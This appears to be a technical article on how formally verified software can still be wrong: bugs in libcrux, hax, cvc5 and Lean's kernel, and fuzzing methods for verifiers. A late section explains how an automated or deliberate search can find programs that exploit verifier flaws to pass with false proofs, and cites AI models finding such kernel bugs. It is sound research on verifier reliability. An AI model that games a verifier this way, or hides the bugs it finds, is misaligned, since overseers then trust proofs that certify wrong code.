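| 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs | The counter returns to zero and the library reuses values that must be unique |
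| No restriction to one form of an ECDSA signature | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
| Extra step in Ed25519 key generation | The seed loses 5 of its 256 bits of randomness |
| Decryption error treated as fatal | One malformed message crashes the process |
| Wrong limit in ML-DSA signature verification | A required check never rejects anything |
| Missing bound for the last row of an ML-DSA signature's hints | The verifier accepts malformed signatures |

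These faults differ in severity. Symbolic Software itself considers 251 bits of randomness secure against guessing. Reusing a message number is much more serious because it can expose messages or let an attacker forge them, but reuse begins only after about 4.3 billion messages in one encryption session. The code checked for overflow, but it compared the 32-bit counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Vulners' *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) describes the fix, a 64-bit counter with checked addition.

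The decryption crash occurred in the unverified wrapper around the verified decryption function. The function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the wrapper stopped the program on any error. The correct handling was in a comment on the next line.

### A substitute for a processor instruction

The first fault in the table involved `vxarq_u64`, an *intrinsic*, which is a function that the compiler turns into a particular processor instruction. This one combines two values and rotates the bits of the result, a step in the SHA-3 hash function. Some ARM processors do not have the instruction, so libcrux included ordinary code to do the same calculation. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* describes what went wrong:

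1. On a processor without the instruction, libcrux used its substitute.
2. The substitute passed the wrong arguments to the calculation.
3. The calculation produced an incorrect SHA-3 hash.
4. The signature code used that hash to generate keys and signatures.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the same seed produced different public keys and signatures on an Ampere ARM server than on an Apple computer. Bhargavan acknowledges that he introduced the bug and that the modern ARM machines he tested on never ran the substitute code. A proof about code that calls the intrinsic would not have caught the bug, because its model can describe the real instruction correctly and still be wrong on a machine that runs the substitute.

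The endianness bug in the messaging app Signal appears to be separate. Signal's post-quantum ratchet keeps replacing encryption keys during a conversation, in a way that should resist future quantum computers. Versions of libcrux for different processors handled byte order differently, and Kobeissi reports that messages failed to decrypt as a result. Like the stub bugs in HACL\*, this kind of error can pass every test on a single type of machine.

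### A signature check that could not fail

ML-DSA is a digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Each signature contains a long list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature unless the absolute value of every number is below a limit. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, that limit is 131,072 − 78 = 130,994.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) shows that the libcrux signature verifier checked numbers against the wrong limit. It doubled the first term in the formula for the limit, which gave 262,066. The format for storing signatures cannot represent numbers above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other implementations rejected. The signing code in the same library used the correct limit.

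A proof of the verifier against an accurate copy of the standard would have failed at this line, but nobody had completed such a proof. The build checked 27 modules that handle tasks like arithmetic and encoding, but accepted the main signing and verification code without proof. GitLab's advisories for *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirm both ML-DSA faults in the table. Cryspen merged fixes on 4 March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

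### The multiplication that ignored one number

With the multiplication error, the hardware was right and the model was wrong, the reverse of the `vxarq_u64` case. AVX2 is a set of instructions on Intel and compatible processors that operate on many numbers at once. To verify code that uses these instructions, Cryspen's developers described their behaviour in F\*. One helper function in this description should multiply two 16-bit numbers, x and y, but it multiplies x by itself.

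An AVX2 instruction that relies on this helper multiplies the numbers in each of two pairs and adds the products. For the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 7), the processor computes 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, but the definition gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13.

F\* did not detect the error because of how the developers had set up the file:

- They marked the definition as hidden from Z3, so the solver never saw that it ignored y.
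- They declared about five facts about the helper without proving them, for example that multiplying by zero gives zero.
- They supplied no implementation file in which F\* would have required proofs of those facts.

F\* therefore accepted the facts as axioms. The word `assume` does not appear in these declarations, so a text search for it would miss them. The axioms also contradict the definition. For x = 3 and y = 0, the axiom gives 0 and the definition gives 9.

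Kobeissi calls the AVX2 proofs built on these axioms unsound. He is right that the axioms contradict the hidden definition, and F\* lets a proof reveal that definition, after which it could prove anything. Symbolic Software claims that the proofs would succeed whether or not the code was correct, but its explanation does not support this for every proof. A proof that never reveals the definition uses only the axioms, which describe ordinary multiplication. The processor does perform ordinary multiplication, so the proof's conclusion could still be true. The firm does not present an incorrect program that F\* accepted because of this error.

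The compiled library never uses the F\* definition, so the mistake did not affect any signatures. It had been in the file since May 2025, and nine AVX2 modules marked for full verification could depend on that definition. Evaluating the definition once with two different nonzero numbers would have exposed the mistake.

### Proofs that the default build skipped

The other three errors in specifications and proofs concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes them.

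ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing and rounding, and later decompresses them to approximately their original values. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor before dividing. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits in the compressed value, so it should add half of that, but the specification adds 1,664 here too. With d = 1, a stored 0 becomes 832 instead of the 0 required by the standard.

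Symbolic Software claims that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but not for d = 11, where both formulas map 0 to 0.

The second error is a missing conversion. ML-KEM switches polynomials between two representations to multiply them quickly, and the specification adds polynomials that are in different representations. The third is a false lemma about reading 12-bit numbers, under which each number fits in a single bit, although it can be as large as 4,095. A developer had added this lemma to remove an `admit`.

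The Rust code handles the first two calculations correctly, but the specification does not. A full verification run should therefore have failed, because F\* could not soundly prove that the two match. The firm argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong formula. That was true of HACL\*'s specification errors, but here nobody could have completed the proof without changing either the code or the formula.

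Nobody noticed because the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. It classified the module with the false lemma as slow, and by default it admitted every solver query in slow modules. A custom proof command also accepted every goal in this mode. The firm found no script or automatic test in the repository that turned full checking on. The build also admitted the module connecting the encryption code to the specification.

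Cryspen's status file nevertheless listed both modules as verified for correctness. A comment at the top of the file containing the false lemma gave its status as "Lax", F\*'s term for checking without the solver. F\* had always skipped the lemma, so a reader who relied on the status file would have wrongly believed it had been checked.

### The disagreement over "verified code"

Symbolic Software published its first findings on 5 February 2026. In his response of 12 February, Bhargavan mentioned two recent libcrux bugs, one in the substitute for the ARM instruction and one in an unverified wrapper around HACL\* code. He wrote that, so far, "no bugs have been found in the verified code". At that point, all the faults the firm had made public were in unverified code. The firm answered the same day with the three ML-KEM errors and added the multiplication error on 19 February.

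If "verified code" means the program that runs, none of the four later findings contradicts Bhargavan. Two are errors in specifications where the Rust code is correct, the multiplication error never reaches the compiled library, and the firm does not connect the false lemma to any wrong output. Kobeissi counts specifications and proofs as part of what Cryspen verified, with good reason, because a wrong specification changes what a successful proof means.

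Other statements in Bhargavan's response are harder to reconcile with the findings. He wrote that the repositories carefully document which modules and properties Cryspen has proved, and that every proposed change must pass re-verification of all the code. If Symbolic Software's description of the build is accurate, the status file was wrong about at least two modules and the default checks skipped some of the proofs. This affects users more directly than the argument about terminology, because the status file shows them where they still need to test and review.

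The two sides also disagree about conduct. The firm says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them a few days later. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and to be patient while it investigated. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), lists several fixes and credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems.

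A more serious AVX2 fault became public in May 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) describes an edge case in which the ML-DSA verifier could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also generated the verification key. Cryspen fixed the error, which was in running code, in version 0.0.9. There is no evidence that the wrong multiplication caused it, and it is unclear whether Cryspen had completed a proof for the function involved.

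### Why the bug counts don't give a failure rate

Across these projects, reviewers mostly found faults in code that the proofs did not cover or in statements that the proofs took as given. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had a similar result when they re-examined `aws-c-common`, a C library of basic data structures that Amazon's engineers had checked with 169 proofs. In *Verifying Verified Code*, they adapted all 169 to a second verification tool and 153 to a third. After a year's work, they had found no new bugs in the library but multiple errors in its specifications. Amazon then reviewed its other proofs and fixed many similar errors.

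These results also depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and caution that they may have missed bugs in other trusted components. Kobeissi examined one company's libraries, looking for failures at the boundary of verification. HACL\*'s users were most likely to find stub bugs because they ran it on platforms its developers had not tested.

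For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems, which suggests that verification helped. They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users.

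These projects are not a random sample, and none of the studies counts the library and system-call models that turned out to be correct. A developer therefore can't use these cases to estimate how likely a particular model is to be wrong.

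## How can the verifier or its solver accept a wrong program?

Even if every library model in a project is accurate, the proof can still be wrong, because the verifier is a large program with bugs of its own. IronFleet's build tool accepted any program at all, but only because it misread Dafny's output. Dafny's reasoning was not at fault. Soundness bugs in the reasoning itself occur in three places:

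- The verifier translates the code into the wrong verification conditions.
- The SMT solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution.
- The kernel of a proof assistant accepts a proof term that does not prove the stated theorem.

A second solver can expose a mistake by the first one, but it can't help if the verification condition is wrong, because both solvers will then correctly check the same wrong formula.

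### Wrong verification conditions

Suppose a verifier had a translation bug that made it treat the 8-bit integers in `octuple` as ordinary whole numbers. If the programmer forgot the precondition, the verification condition would be:

> For every integer x, the returned value 4x + 4x equals 8x.

The correct condition also requires 2x, 4x and 8x to lie between −128 and 127. The formula without these bounds is true, so any solver would correctly confirm it and the verifier would accept the function, even though it would overflow when a caller passed 100.

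A translator needs a rule for every feature of the language, so its developers have many chances to make a mistake. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who built a verifier for graphics processors and later turned to testing verifiers, points out that developers can use existing software to parse a real language but must still decide how to handle each of its odd features. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan noted that Dafny's verifier has had soundness bugs.

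Lean's developers fixed a fault in this step in August 2026. Lean's `vcgen` command produces verification conditions from a program and its contracts, much as Dafny does. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), `vcgen` could report success on a program with an unreachable branch even though it had left a placeholder in the proof. `vcgen` failed to check for remaining placeholders, but Lean's kernel does check for them and rejected the proof, so the fault was not a soundness bug.

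The kernel stopped a similar error in `grind`, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs automatically. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), `grind` could treat two ways of writing the same fixed-width binary number as different values, and in one case it built a proof on that mistake. Dafny and Verus have no such kernel, so if either lost a proof obligation during translation, no later step would detect the loss.

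### A missing check in cvc5

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in the solver. TBTL develops NAVe, a verifier for programs that produce *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone show that a computation is correct without revealing its private data. Several blockchain systems that use these proofs each secure hundreds of millions of dollars.

A zero-knowledge program corresponds to a set of polynomial equations over a *finite field*. Here, the field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a very large prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. For example, the equation w(w − 1) = 0 forces w to be 0 or 1. NAVe uses the solver cvc5, as Verus uses Z3, to search for values that satisfy the equations but violate a required property.

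These programs often split a number C into n bits:

> b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹bₙ₋₁ = C

The largest number that n bits can represent is 2ⁿ − 1, so the equation has no solution in bits if C is 2ⁿ or more. One of cvc5's finite-field solvers, the split solver, used this fact as a shortcut. The shortcut is valid only if other equations force every b to be 0 or 1, but the solver did not check this.

TBTL reduced the failure to a single equation:

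> 2w₀ + w₁ = 4

This equation has several solutions, including w₀ = 0, w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 2, w₁ = 0. The solver treated the left side as a sum of two bits, found that 4 is not less than 2², and returned "unsatisfiable", although the formula did not require either variable to be a bit. Without that requirement, an equation of this form always has a solution, because b₀ can equal C while the other variables equal 0. One such equation could make the solver reject a much larger formula.

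The split solver handles the sum and the bit requirements separately, because reasoning about them together takes time that grows exponentially with the number of bits. But the shortcut needs information from both, which helps explain the mistake. The right test was already in the code a few lines further down, guarding a different step. TBTL's fix moved six lines, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

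This bug is a particular problem for zero-knowledge programs. If a programmer forgets the equations that restrict certain variables to 0 or 1, an attacker may be able to use other values. A verifier should find those values as counterexamples, but the faulty shortcut could discard them. TBTL found the bug while testing NAVe on a set of programs, and says the open-source version of Picus, another verifier, also uses the split solver. TBTL does not report any flawed program that passed verification because of the bug.

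### Missing checks in Lean's kernel

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the kernel (issue 14484 in Lean's tracker). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* explains that Lean's kernel rejected *free variables* in definitions and theorems but did not check for them in *opaque* declarations, whose bodies Lean hides from later proofs. A free variable is one that nothing introduces, such as n in "n + 1 > n" without a phrase like "for every n". The missing check made it possible to prove `False`, and therefore anything else. The proof of `False` contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms, so listing its axioms in Lean would not have revealed the problem.

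Only a malicious *metaprogram*, a program that constructs Lean code and proofs, running in the same process as the kernel could trigger this bug. An ordinary mistake in a proof would not. Lean's developers point out that such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the next kernel bug, which allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Comparator did not stop it. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made twelve changes to harden the kernel, including the two earlier fixes. The developers label five of the twelve as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of those five problems affected comparator's users. The other six changes add precautionary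 checks or fix faults not known to affect soundness.

Faults in the code around a kernel can also produce a convincing false result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a meaningless proof of the theorem. The security company found the fault with GPT-5.6 while testing new code-review instructions. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and Trail of Bits stresses that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel. Lean's release notes list a fix for that function, which could use memory the program had already freed.

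### How testers find these bugs

The main technique for finding these bugs is *fuzzing*, which runs a tool on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. Crashes are easy to recognise, but to find a soundness bug the tester needs to know the right answer. Testers call the difficulty of determining that answer the *oracle problem*.

Generating useful test inputs is already difficult. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) fuzzed VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs. A fuzzer with no information about the input language found no bugs because the parser rejected most of its inputs. Fuzzers that followed the language's grammar found, for example, that VerCors crashed on an empty list of named constants and that its C++ parser failed on names made up entirely of the letters u and l.

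A generator can also build programs whose correct verdict is known in advance. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, a report by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues on a June 2025 seminar, describes one such tool, Minotaur, which turns logical formulas into C programs. In a simplified example, the formula "x > 3 and x < 5" becomes a program that reaches an error if x satisfies both conditions. The value 4 does, so a tool that calls the program safe has a soundness bug. No value satisfies "x > 5 and x < 3", so the error in that program is unreachable, and a tool that reports it is raising a false alarm.

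Testers can compare tools to find bugs without working out the correct answer themselves. *Once4All* (2025) presents a fuzzer that uses a language model to write generators for solver formulas. It counts a soundness bug whenever one solver returns "satisfiable" and another returns "unsatisfiable" for the same formula. Comparison works for kernels too. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records another false proof that the official kernel accepted in version 4.33.0 but other kernels rejected.

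Comparing two tools works only if both support the feature being tested and they don't make the same mistake. TBTL describes cvc5 as one of the first general-purpose solvers with built-in support for finite fields, so testers had few other solvers to compare it with. Another checker for Lean proofs, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had ported the relevant code from that kernel.

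A third approach needs only one tool. The tester changes a formula in a way that must preserve the answer, and then checks whether the solver's answer changes. Donaldson explains *semantic fusion*, a technique from 2020, with these two formulas:

> First: x > 0 and x > 1
>
> Second: y < 0 and y < 1

Both have solutions, such as x = 2 and y = −1. The technique introduces a new variable z, equal to x + y. It then replaces some occurrences of x with z − y, and some occurrences of y with z − x:

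> Fused: x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The new formula looks quite different, but x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 still satisfy every part of it, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug. To test for wrong "satisfiable" answers, the tester joins two formulas that have no solution with "or", makes similar replacements and adds the condition z = x + y. The result must still have no solution.

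### Counting the bugs

Bug totals can mislead because they often combine faults with very different consequences. Besides soundness bugs, they may include *completeness* or *precision* bugs, which make a verifier reject a correct program, and crashes, which usually produce no verdict.

The usual definition of a soundness bug is broader for solvers. It includes wrong "satisfiable" answers, which normally make a verifier reject a good program, as well as wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, which can make it accept a bad one. *Once4All* counts both. It also mentions a collection of about 3,700 formulas from the bug trackers of Z3, cvc5 and other solvers, but these triggered bugs of various kinds, so the number is weak evidence of how often a solver produces a false proof.

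The table lists counts separately where the researchers did. The years given are for the reports, and some of the work presented at the 2025 seminar may be older.

| Campaign | Tools tested | Year | Soundness bugs | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | Frama-C, an analysis platform for C | 2012 (history) | Not separated | 50 in total |
| Equifuzz | Commercial hardware equivalence checkers | 2025 | 7 | 5 false alarms |
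| Sherlock | 8 analyzers for C and C++ | 2025 | 16 | 8 |
| Minotaur | 11 program analyzers | 2025 | Not separated | 30 in total, including soundness bugs and false alarms |
| DIVER | Z3, cvc5 and dReal | 2025 | Not separated | 25 in total, including soundness bugs and wrong solutions |
| AValAnCHE | VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java | 2026 | Not sought | 3, of which 2 were new |
| AValAnCHE | Dafny | 2026 | Not sought | 0 |

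Nauta and colleagues designed their fuzzer, AValAnCHE, to find crashes, so the fact that it found no bugs in Dafny is not evidence that Dafny's verdicts are sound. They suggest that Dafny may have done well because earlier researchers had already tested it with dedicated tools. XDsmith (2022) tests the verifier's reasoning by generating Dafny programs with known verdicts, while fuzz-d (2023) and DafnyFuzz (2024) mainly look for errors in Dafny's compiler. Donaldson says that, in fuzzing generally, the number of bugs found depends as much on how reliable the tested tool already was as on how clever the fuzzer is.

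The hardware results show that the same fault can cause both false alarms and false proofs. An *equivalence checker* compares a software description of a chip component with the hardware design, and companies rely on its result when they approve a design for production. Equifuzz generates complicated software descriptions that are known to be equivalent to trivial hardware. Suppose a description always produces 7, but the checker calculates 9 and so reports a mismatch with hardware that outputs 7, which is a false alarm. The tester can then use the checker to compare the same description with hardware that outputs 9. If the checker reports a match, the fault has also produced a false proof.

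### Do these bugs matter in practice?

Donaldson helped build Equifuzz and has fuzzed Dafny's compiler, but he writes that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous bugs in verifiers and similar tools are. At the 2025 seminar, he argued against proactively fuzzing these tools, while John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, argued in favour of it.

Sceptics argue that several things must go wrong before a verifier bug causes harm. Christakis and colleagues list five conditions: the verifier has a bug, the user's program has a bug, the first bug hides the second, testing and review also miss it, and it then causes a serious failure. The seminar's example was a Dafny bug that participants considered too unusual to occur in real code. The sceptics also thought mistakes in specifications, libraries and compilers were more likely. Fuzzing costs money to maintain, and developers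 may not fix the bugs it finds. Some participants had seen Kotlin's developers prioritise errors introduced by a new version of the language over older ones, even when the older ones affected the soundness of its type checker.

Suppose, for illustration, that one function in 100 contains a bug and a verifier fault affects one function in 10,000. If the two are unrelated, about one function in a million contains a bug that the fault could hide. Testing and review would catch some of those bugs.

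Regehr's side replied that one fault in a verifier can affect many programs at once. They added that nobody can predict which bugs users will encounter, and that verifiers matter more as developers rely on proofs instead of tests. Amazon, for example, depends on analysis tools in a system that handles billions of queries a day.

The evidence from real projects mostly supports Donaldson when the code's author is honest. The faults in Verdi, Chapar and libcrux were largely in unverified code and specifications, as he would expect. Lean's bug 14484 required a malicious metaprogram, which no honest author would write by accident. The cvc5 bug better supports Regehr, because TBTL ran into it with ordinary test programs and could reproduce it with one linear equation. So a careful developer can encounter some soundness bugs without looking for them.

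Developers who use verifiers every day complain more about correct programs failing verification than about wrong ones passing. Renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof fail because the solver takes a different path. Donaldson cites engineers on Amazon's verified authorization engine, who reported that this problem worsened as the code grew, until it delayed deployments.

### When the author searches for a passing result

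The estimate of one in a million assumes that the program's bug and the verifier's fault are unrelated. That assumption fails if an author keeps changing a wrong program until the verifier accepts it. In the same example, each wrong version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing because of the verifier's fault. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 wrong versions passes is:

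> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An automated search that generates many candidates and keeps whichever one passes selects for programs that exploit verifier bugs, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Correct candidates pass too, so the risk is greatest when the task is very hard or when the specification is impossible to meet and only a false proof can pass.

A deliberate search is more efficient, because the author can study the verifier's source code and look for a missing check. The fact that a verifier flaw appears only in an edge case then offers little protection. The author can arrange the first three of the five conditions on the seminar's list, which leaves whether tests and reviewers notice the bug and how much damage it does.

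In a March 2026 experiment, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 used tips from experts to search for proofs of `False` in proof assistants. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and three in two unofficial Lean checkers. The experimenter cautioned that the tips for the different systems were unequal. The results therefore don't show that Rocq is less sound than Lean. They also don't show how many of these bugs the model would have found without help.

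The zero for Lean soon stopped being a sign of safety. Hulin found a kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol about four months later, and other kernel bugs followed within weeks. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes from the Lean developers' account, includes Joachim Breitner's hypothesis that two such bugs, one in the kernel and one in an independent checker, may have been found so close together because models are now strong enough to find them. Hulin and Trail of Bits both used AI models to find faults that Lean's developers could then fix. The same kind of search would also help an author who wanted a false proof to pass and had no reason to report the bug.

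## What can change between the verified source and the running program?

Even a correct verifier with accurate library models can prove something about a different program from the one that runs. Tools translate the source twice, once into the prover's input language and once into executable code. If the first translation changes the program's meaning, the proof is not about the source program, and if the second does, the proof is about the source program but the computer runs a different one.

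### From Rust to F\*

Dafny and Verus internally translate code into formulas that few users read. hax, the tool that Cryspen uses for libcrux, writes a complete F\* program that people can compare with the Rust source. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues designed hax to serve several provers because each handles some kinds of goal better than others. It can also produce code for Rocq and for ProVerif, which analyzes security protocols.

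According to Symbolic Software, hax takes the program from the Rust compiler after type checking, passes it through 35 phases and prints the result as F\*. Each phase removes one feature of Rust, such as references or loops. A loop becomes a call to a function whose arguments include the loop's condition and body. hax checks that the output has the right form, but nobody has proved that it has the same meaning as the input.

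hax can translate only part of Rust, so developers sometimes have to change the program first. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) shows this with a small library that computes greatest common divisors. hax could not handle a loop that ended with a `break`, so the developers rewrote the loop with an ordinary condition. The F\* library also had no model of the function that counts the zeros at the end of a binary number. They declared that function themselves and added five facts about it without proof.

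One of these facts is that removing the final zeros from a binary number never makes it larger. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and removing its two final zeros leaves 11, which is 3. The fact holds for the unsigned numbers in this library but would fail for negative ones, because the same operation turns −4 into −1. F\* does not require a proof, so the developer has to notice this limit.

### Loops without a termination measure

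F\* requires a proof that every loop ends. The programmer usually supplies a *termination measure*, a quantity that is never negative and gets smaller on each pass. Euclid's algorithm, for instance, repeatedly replaces (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, until b is 0. A suitable measure is b, which takes the values 18, 12, 6 and 0 when the algorithm starts from 48 and 18.

If the programmer supplies no measure, hax uses the constant 0. F\* must then prove that the measure after each pass is smaller than the measure before it:

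> 0 < 0

Kobeissi examined this default in his audit of hax, an April 2026 preprint. His test program signs messages with ML-DSA, which combines a secret s₁ with a random mask y and a public value c to get z = y + cs₁. The signer retries with a new mask until every number in z is below a limit. Rejecting the other candidates prevents z from revealing anything about s₁, which an attacker could otherwise recover from about 1,000 signatures.

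With a measure of 0, F\* can't use the loop's body to prove anything about the finished signature. Symbolic Software adds that if a developer reversed the loop's condition, the code would leak the secret, and F\* still couldn't reason about the translated loop. Ordinary tests would catch the reversed condition, because a correct signature verifier would reject some of the resulting signatures.

But F\* rejects a program with an obligation that nobody can prove, rather than producing a false proof. Cryspen's tutorial, published four months before the audit, shows F\* rejecting Euclid's algorithm for this reason and tells the reader to supply a measure. In Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2026), a sequel with the same title, Lean gets stuck on the same false inequality. Symbolic Software's ML-DSA file also failed full verification, although the firm attributes the failure to an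 unrelated limitation of F\*.

The default becomes dangerous when a project skips the check. The firm reports that projects using hax accept modules that contain such loops without full verification, as libcrux's build did with slow modules.

A developer can also skip the check by accident. F\*'s lax mode doesn't use the solver, but it ends with the same message as a full run: "All verification conditions discharged successfully". The build file in Cryspen's tutorial saves the lax result and reuses it when the developer later asks for full verification. Cryspen calls this a dangerous flaw and tells readers to delete the saved results before running full verification.

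Loops that can return early have a further problem, because hax translates them into calls to a function for which F\* has only a type. Kobeissi's second loop example selects random numbers for ML-KEM that must all be below 3,329. F\* could not prove that they are below this limit even if the programmer supplied a correct measure.

### Overflow in release builds

Rust developers normally test a *debug build* and ship a faster *release build*. hax models the debug build, which *panics* (stops with an error) if an addition overflows. The release build instead wraps the number around and continues.

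Suppose a developer verifies `octuple` with hax, and unverified code then calls it with 100. The two builds behave differently from the first doubling:

| Step | Exact value | Debug build | Release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 200 | Panics | −56 |
| Second doubling | 400 | | −112 |
| Third doubling | 800 | | 32 |

The proof is sound, because the precondition excludes 100 and F\* enforces it on every verified caller. The model is wrong only about what happens when an unverified caller breaks the precondition. In the model, the program stops, but the release build returns 32.

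Symbolic Software's example is Barrett reduction, a fast way to calculate remainders. ML-KEM relies on it, and a wrong remainder corrupts later calculations. The firm says some real callers skip the intermediate steps that keep numbers within the limit. It recommends that hax offer a second model in which addition wraps.

### 113 operations without definitions

At the time of the audit, hax's F\* library declared but did not define 113 operations, about 19 percent of its model of integers. One was bit rotation, which moves every bit to the left and puts those that fall off the end back on the right. Rotating 10010000 by one place gives 00100001.

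The encryption algorithm ChaCha20 rotates 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F\* model specified only that a rotation takes two 32-bit numbers and returns another. The model is true but weak, like the contract for `read` that guarantees nothing about the buffer.

Symbolic Software concludes that a faulty version of ChaCha20 with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also verify. That is true if the contract only rules out panics. But if the contract describes the result using the same rotation function with the correct amounts, F\* would reject the faulty version, because it could not show that rotating by 15 places gives the same result as rotating by 16. The missing definition still prevented F\* from connecting a rotation to the individual bits, or to a specification that describes rotation in another way. HACL\* avoids this problem by defining rotation in terms of simpler shifts.

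### Results for the five test files

The firm ran F\* on all five of its translated examples with full checking turned on.

| Test file | Gap it demonstrates | Fault in the Rust code | Full verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | Termination measure of 0 | None | Failed |
| ML-KEM Barrett reduction | Overflow in release builds | None if callers respect the precondition | Passed |
| Ed25519 key preparation | False assumption in the source | Sets a bit that it should clear | Passed |
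| ML-KEM sampling | Measure of 0 and an undefined loop function | None reported | Failed |
| ChaCha20 | Undefined rotation | None | Passed |

Symbolic Software calls the three passes its strongest findings, but in two of them F\* accepted correct code. The Ed25519 file contains a mistake, along with an explicit assumption that the mistake is absent. The assumption contradicts the code, so the proof is vacuous. Tests that sign and verify a message still pass. A careless `assume` can make a proof vacuous in any verifier, even if the translation is perfect.

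The audit shows that a successful hax proof can cover less than a reader might expect. But in the five files, F\* never fully accepts wrong code unless the programmer supplies a false assumption.

The firm also found that hax produces real proof obligations for loops over a fixed range, arithmetic with stated bounds, and array operations at known positions. Every ordinary addition or multiplication produces an overflow check. The firm confirmed by experiment that F\* rejects a function whose body violates its postcondition.

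It describes two gaps as fundamental to hax's design. hax erases Rust's references, and it doesn't model the code that Rust runs automatically when a program finishes with a value. Programmers use such code to wipe secret keys from memory, for example. To cover these features, a translator would have to start from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as Aeneas does.

### Cryspen's changes to hax

Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about the zero measure before it published the audit, and described the fix as a one-line change. Bhargavan had already written in February that people must review and test hax along with F\* and the Rust compiler. Cryspen's monthly development posts from April to August 2026 don't mention the audit, but some of the work they describe addresses its criticisms. The May post, *This Month in Hax* (2026), lists an F\* library change whose title includes "concrete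 rotate_left", which suggests that rotation now has a definition.

Cryspen's *Core-models* explains a broader change in how the developers model Rust's core library. They used to write a separate model for each prover by hand. Now they write one simplified version of the library in Rust and translate it for every prover. Because this version runs, they can test it against the real library. For many values of x, a test checks that:

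> convert(real function(x)) = model function(convert(x))

Here, "convert" turns an ordinary Rust value into the corresponding value in the model. The tests must cover every line of the model, with a few exceptions the developers have justified. Such tests can't reveal a mistake in the translation, so the developers also record the results of particular Rust calls and check that the translated Lean code returns the same results. They haven't yet built these tests for F\*.

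Cryspen lists three parts that users still have to trust: the Rust models, a small set of hand-written definitions for each prover, and the translation. The models cover only 35 of the core library's 55 modules, and about 20 percent of the items in those modules.

Version 0.4 of hax translates Rust to Lean through Aeneas, while the F\* route still uses the older engine. The release also closes two gaps. Earlier versions silently dropped some contracts they could not translate, so the prover never received them. The hax command also reported success to other programs after a failed translation, so the failure could go unnoticed in an automatic build. Cryspen now suggests that builds repeat the translation and compare the result with the saved files. Otherwise, a developer can change the Rust code and keep checking a proof about the old version.

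### CompCert's unverified parts

For the second translation, from source code to machine code, CompCert has a far stronger guarantee than an ordinary compiler. Its proof covers a compiler written mostly in Rocq's own language. To produce a compiler that people can run, Rocq extracts that code to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler combines it with some hand-written code. Monniaux and Boulmé examine each part that the proof leaves on trust:

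- **Rocq's kernel.** Developers have found about one critical bug in Rocq per year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers have used one by accident to prove something false.
- **Extraction and the OCaml compiler.** They know of no extraction bug that makes CompCert generate wrong code. They also point out that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so it hasn't had thorough testing.
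- **Logical axioms.** CompCert adds three common ones, and logicians have shown that these don't contradict Rocq's logic.
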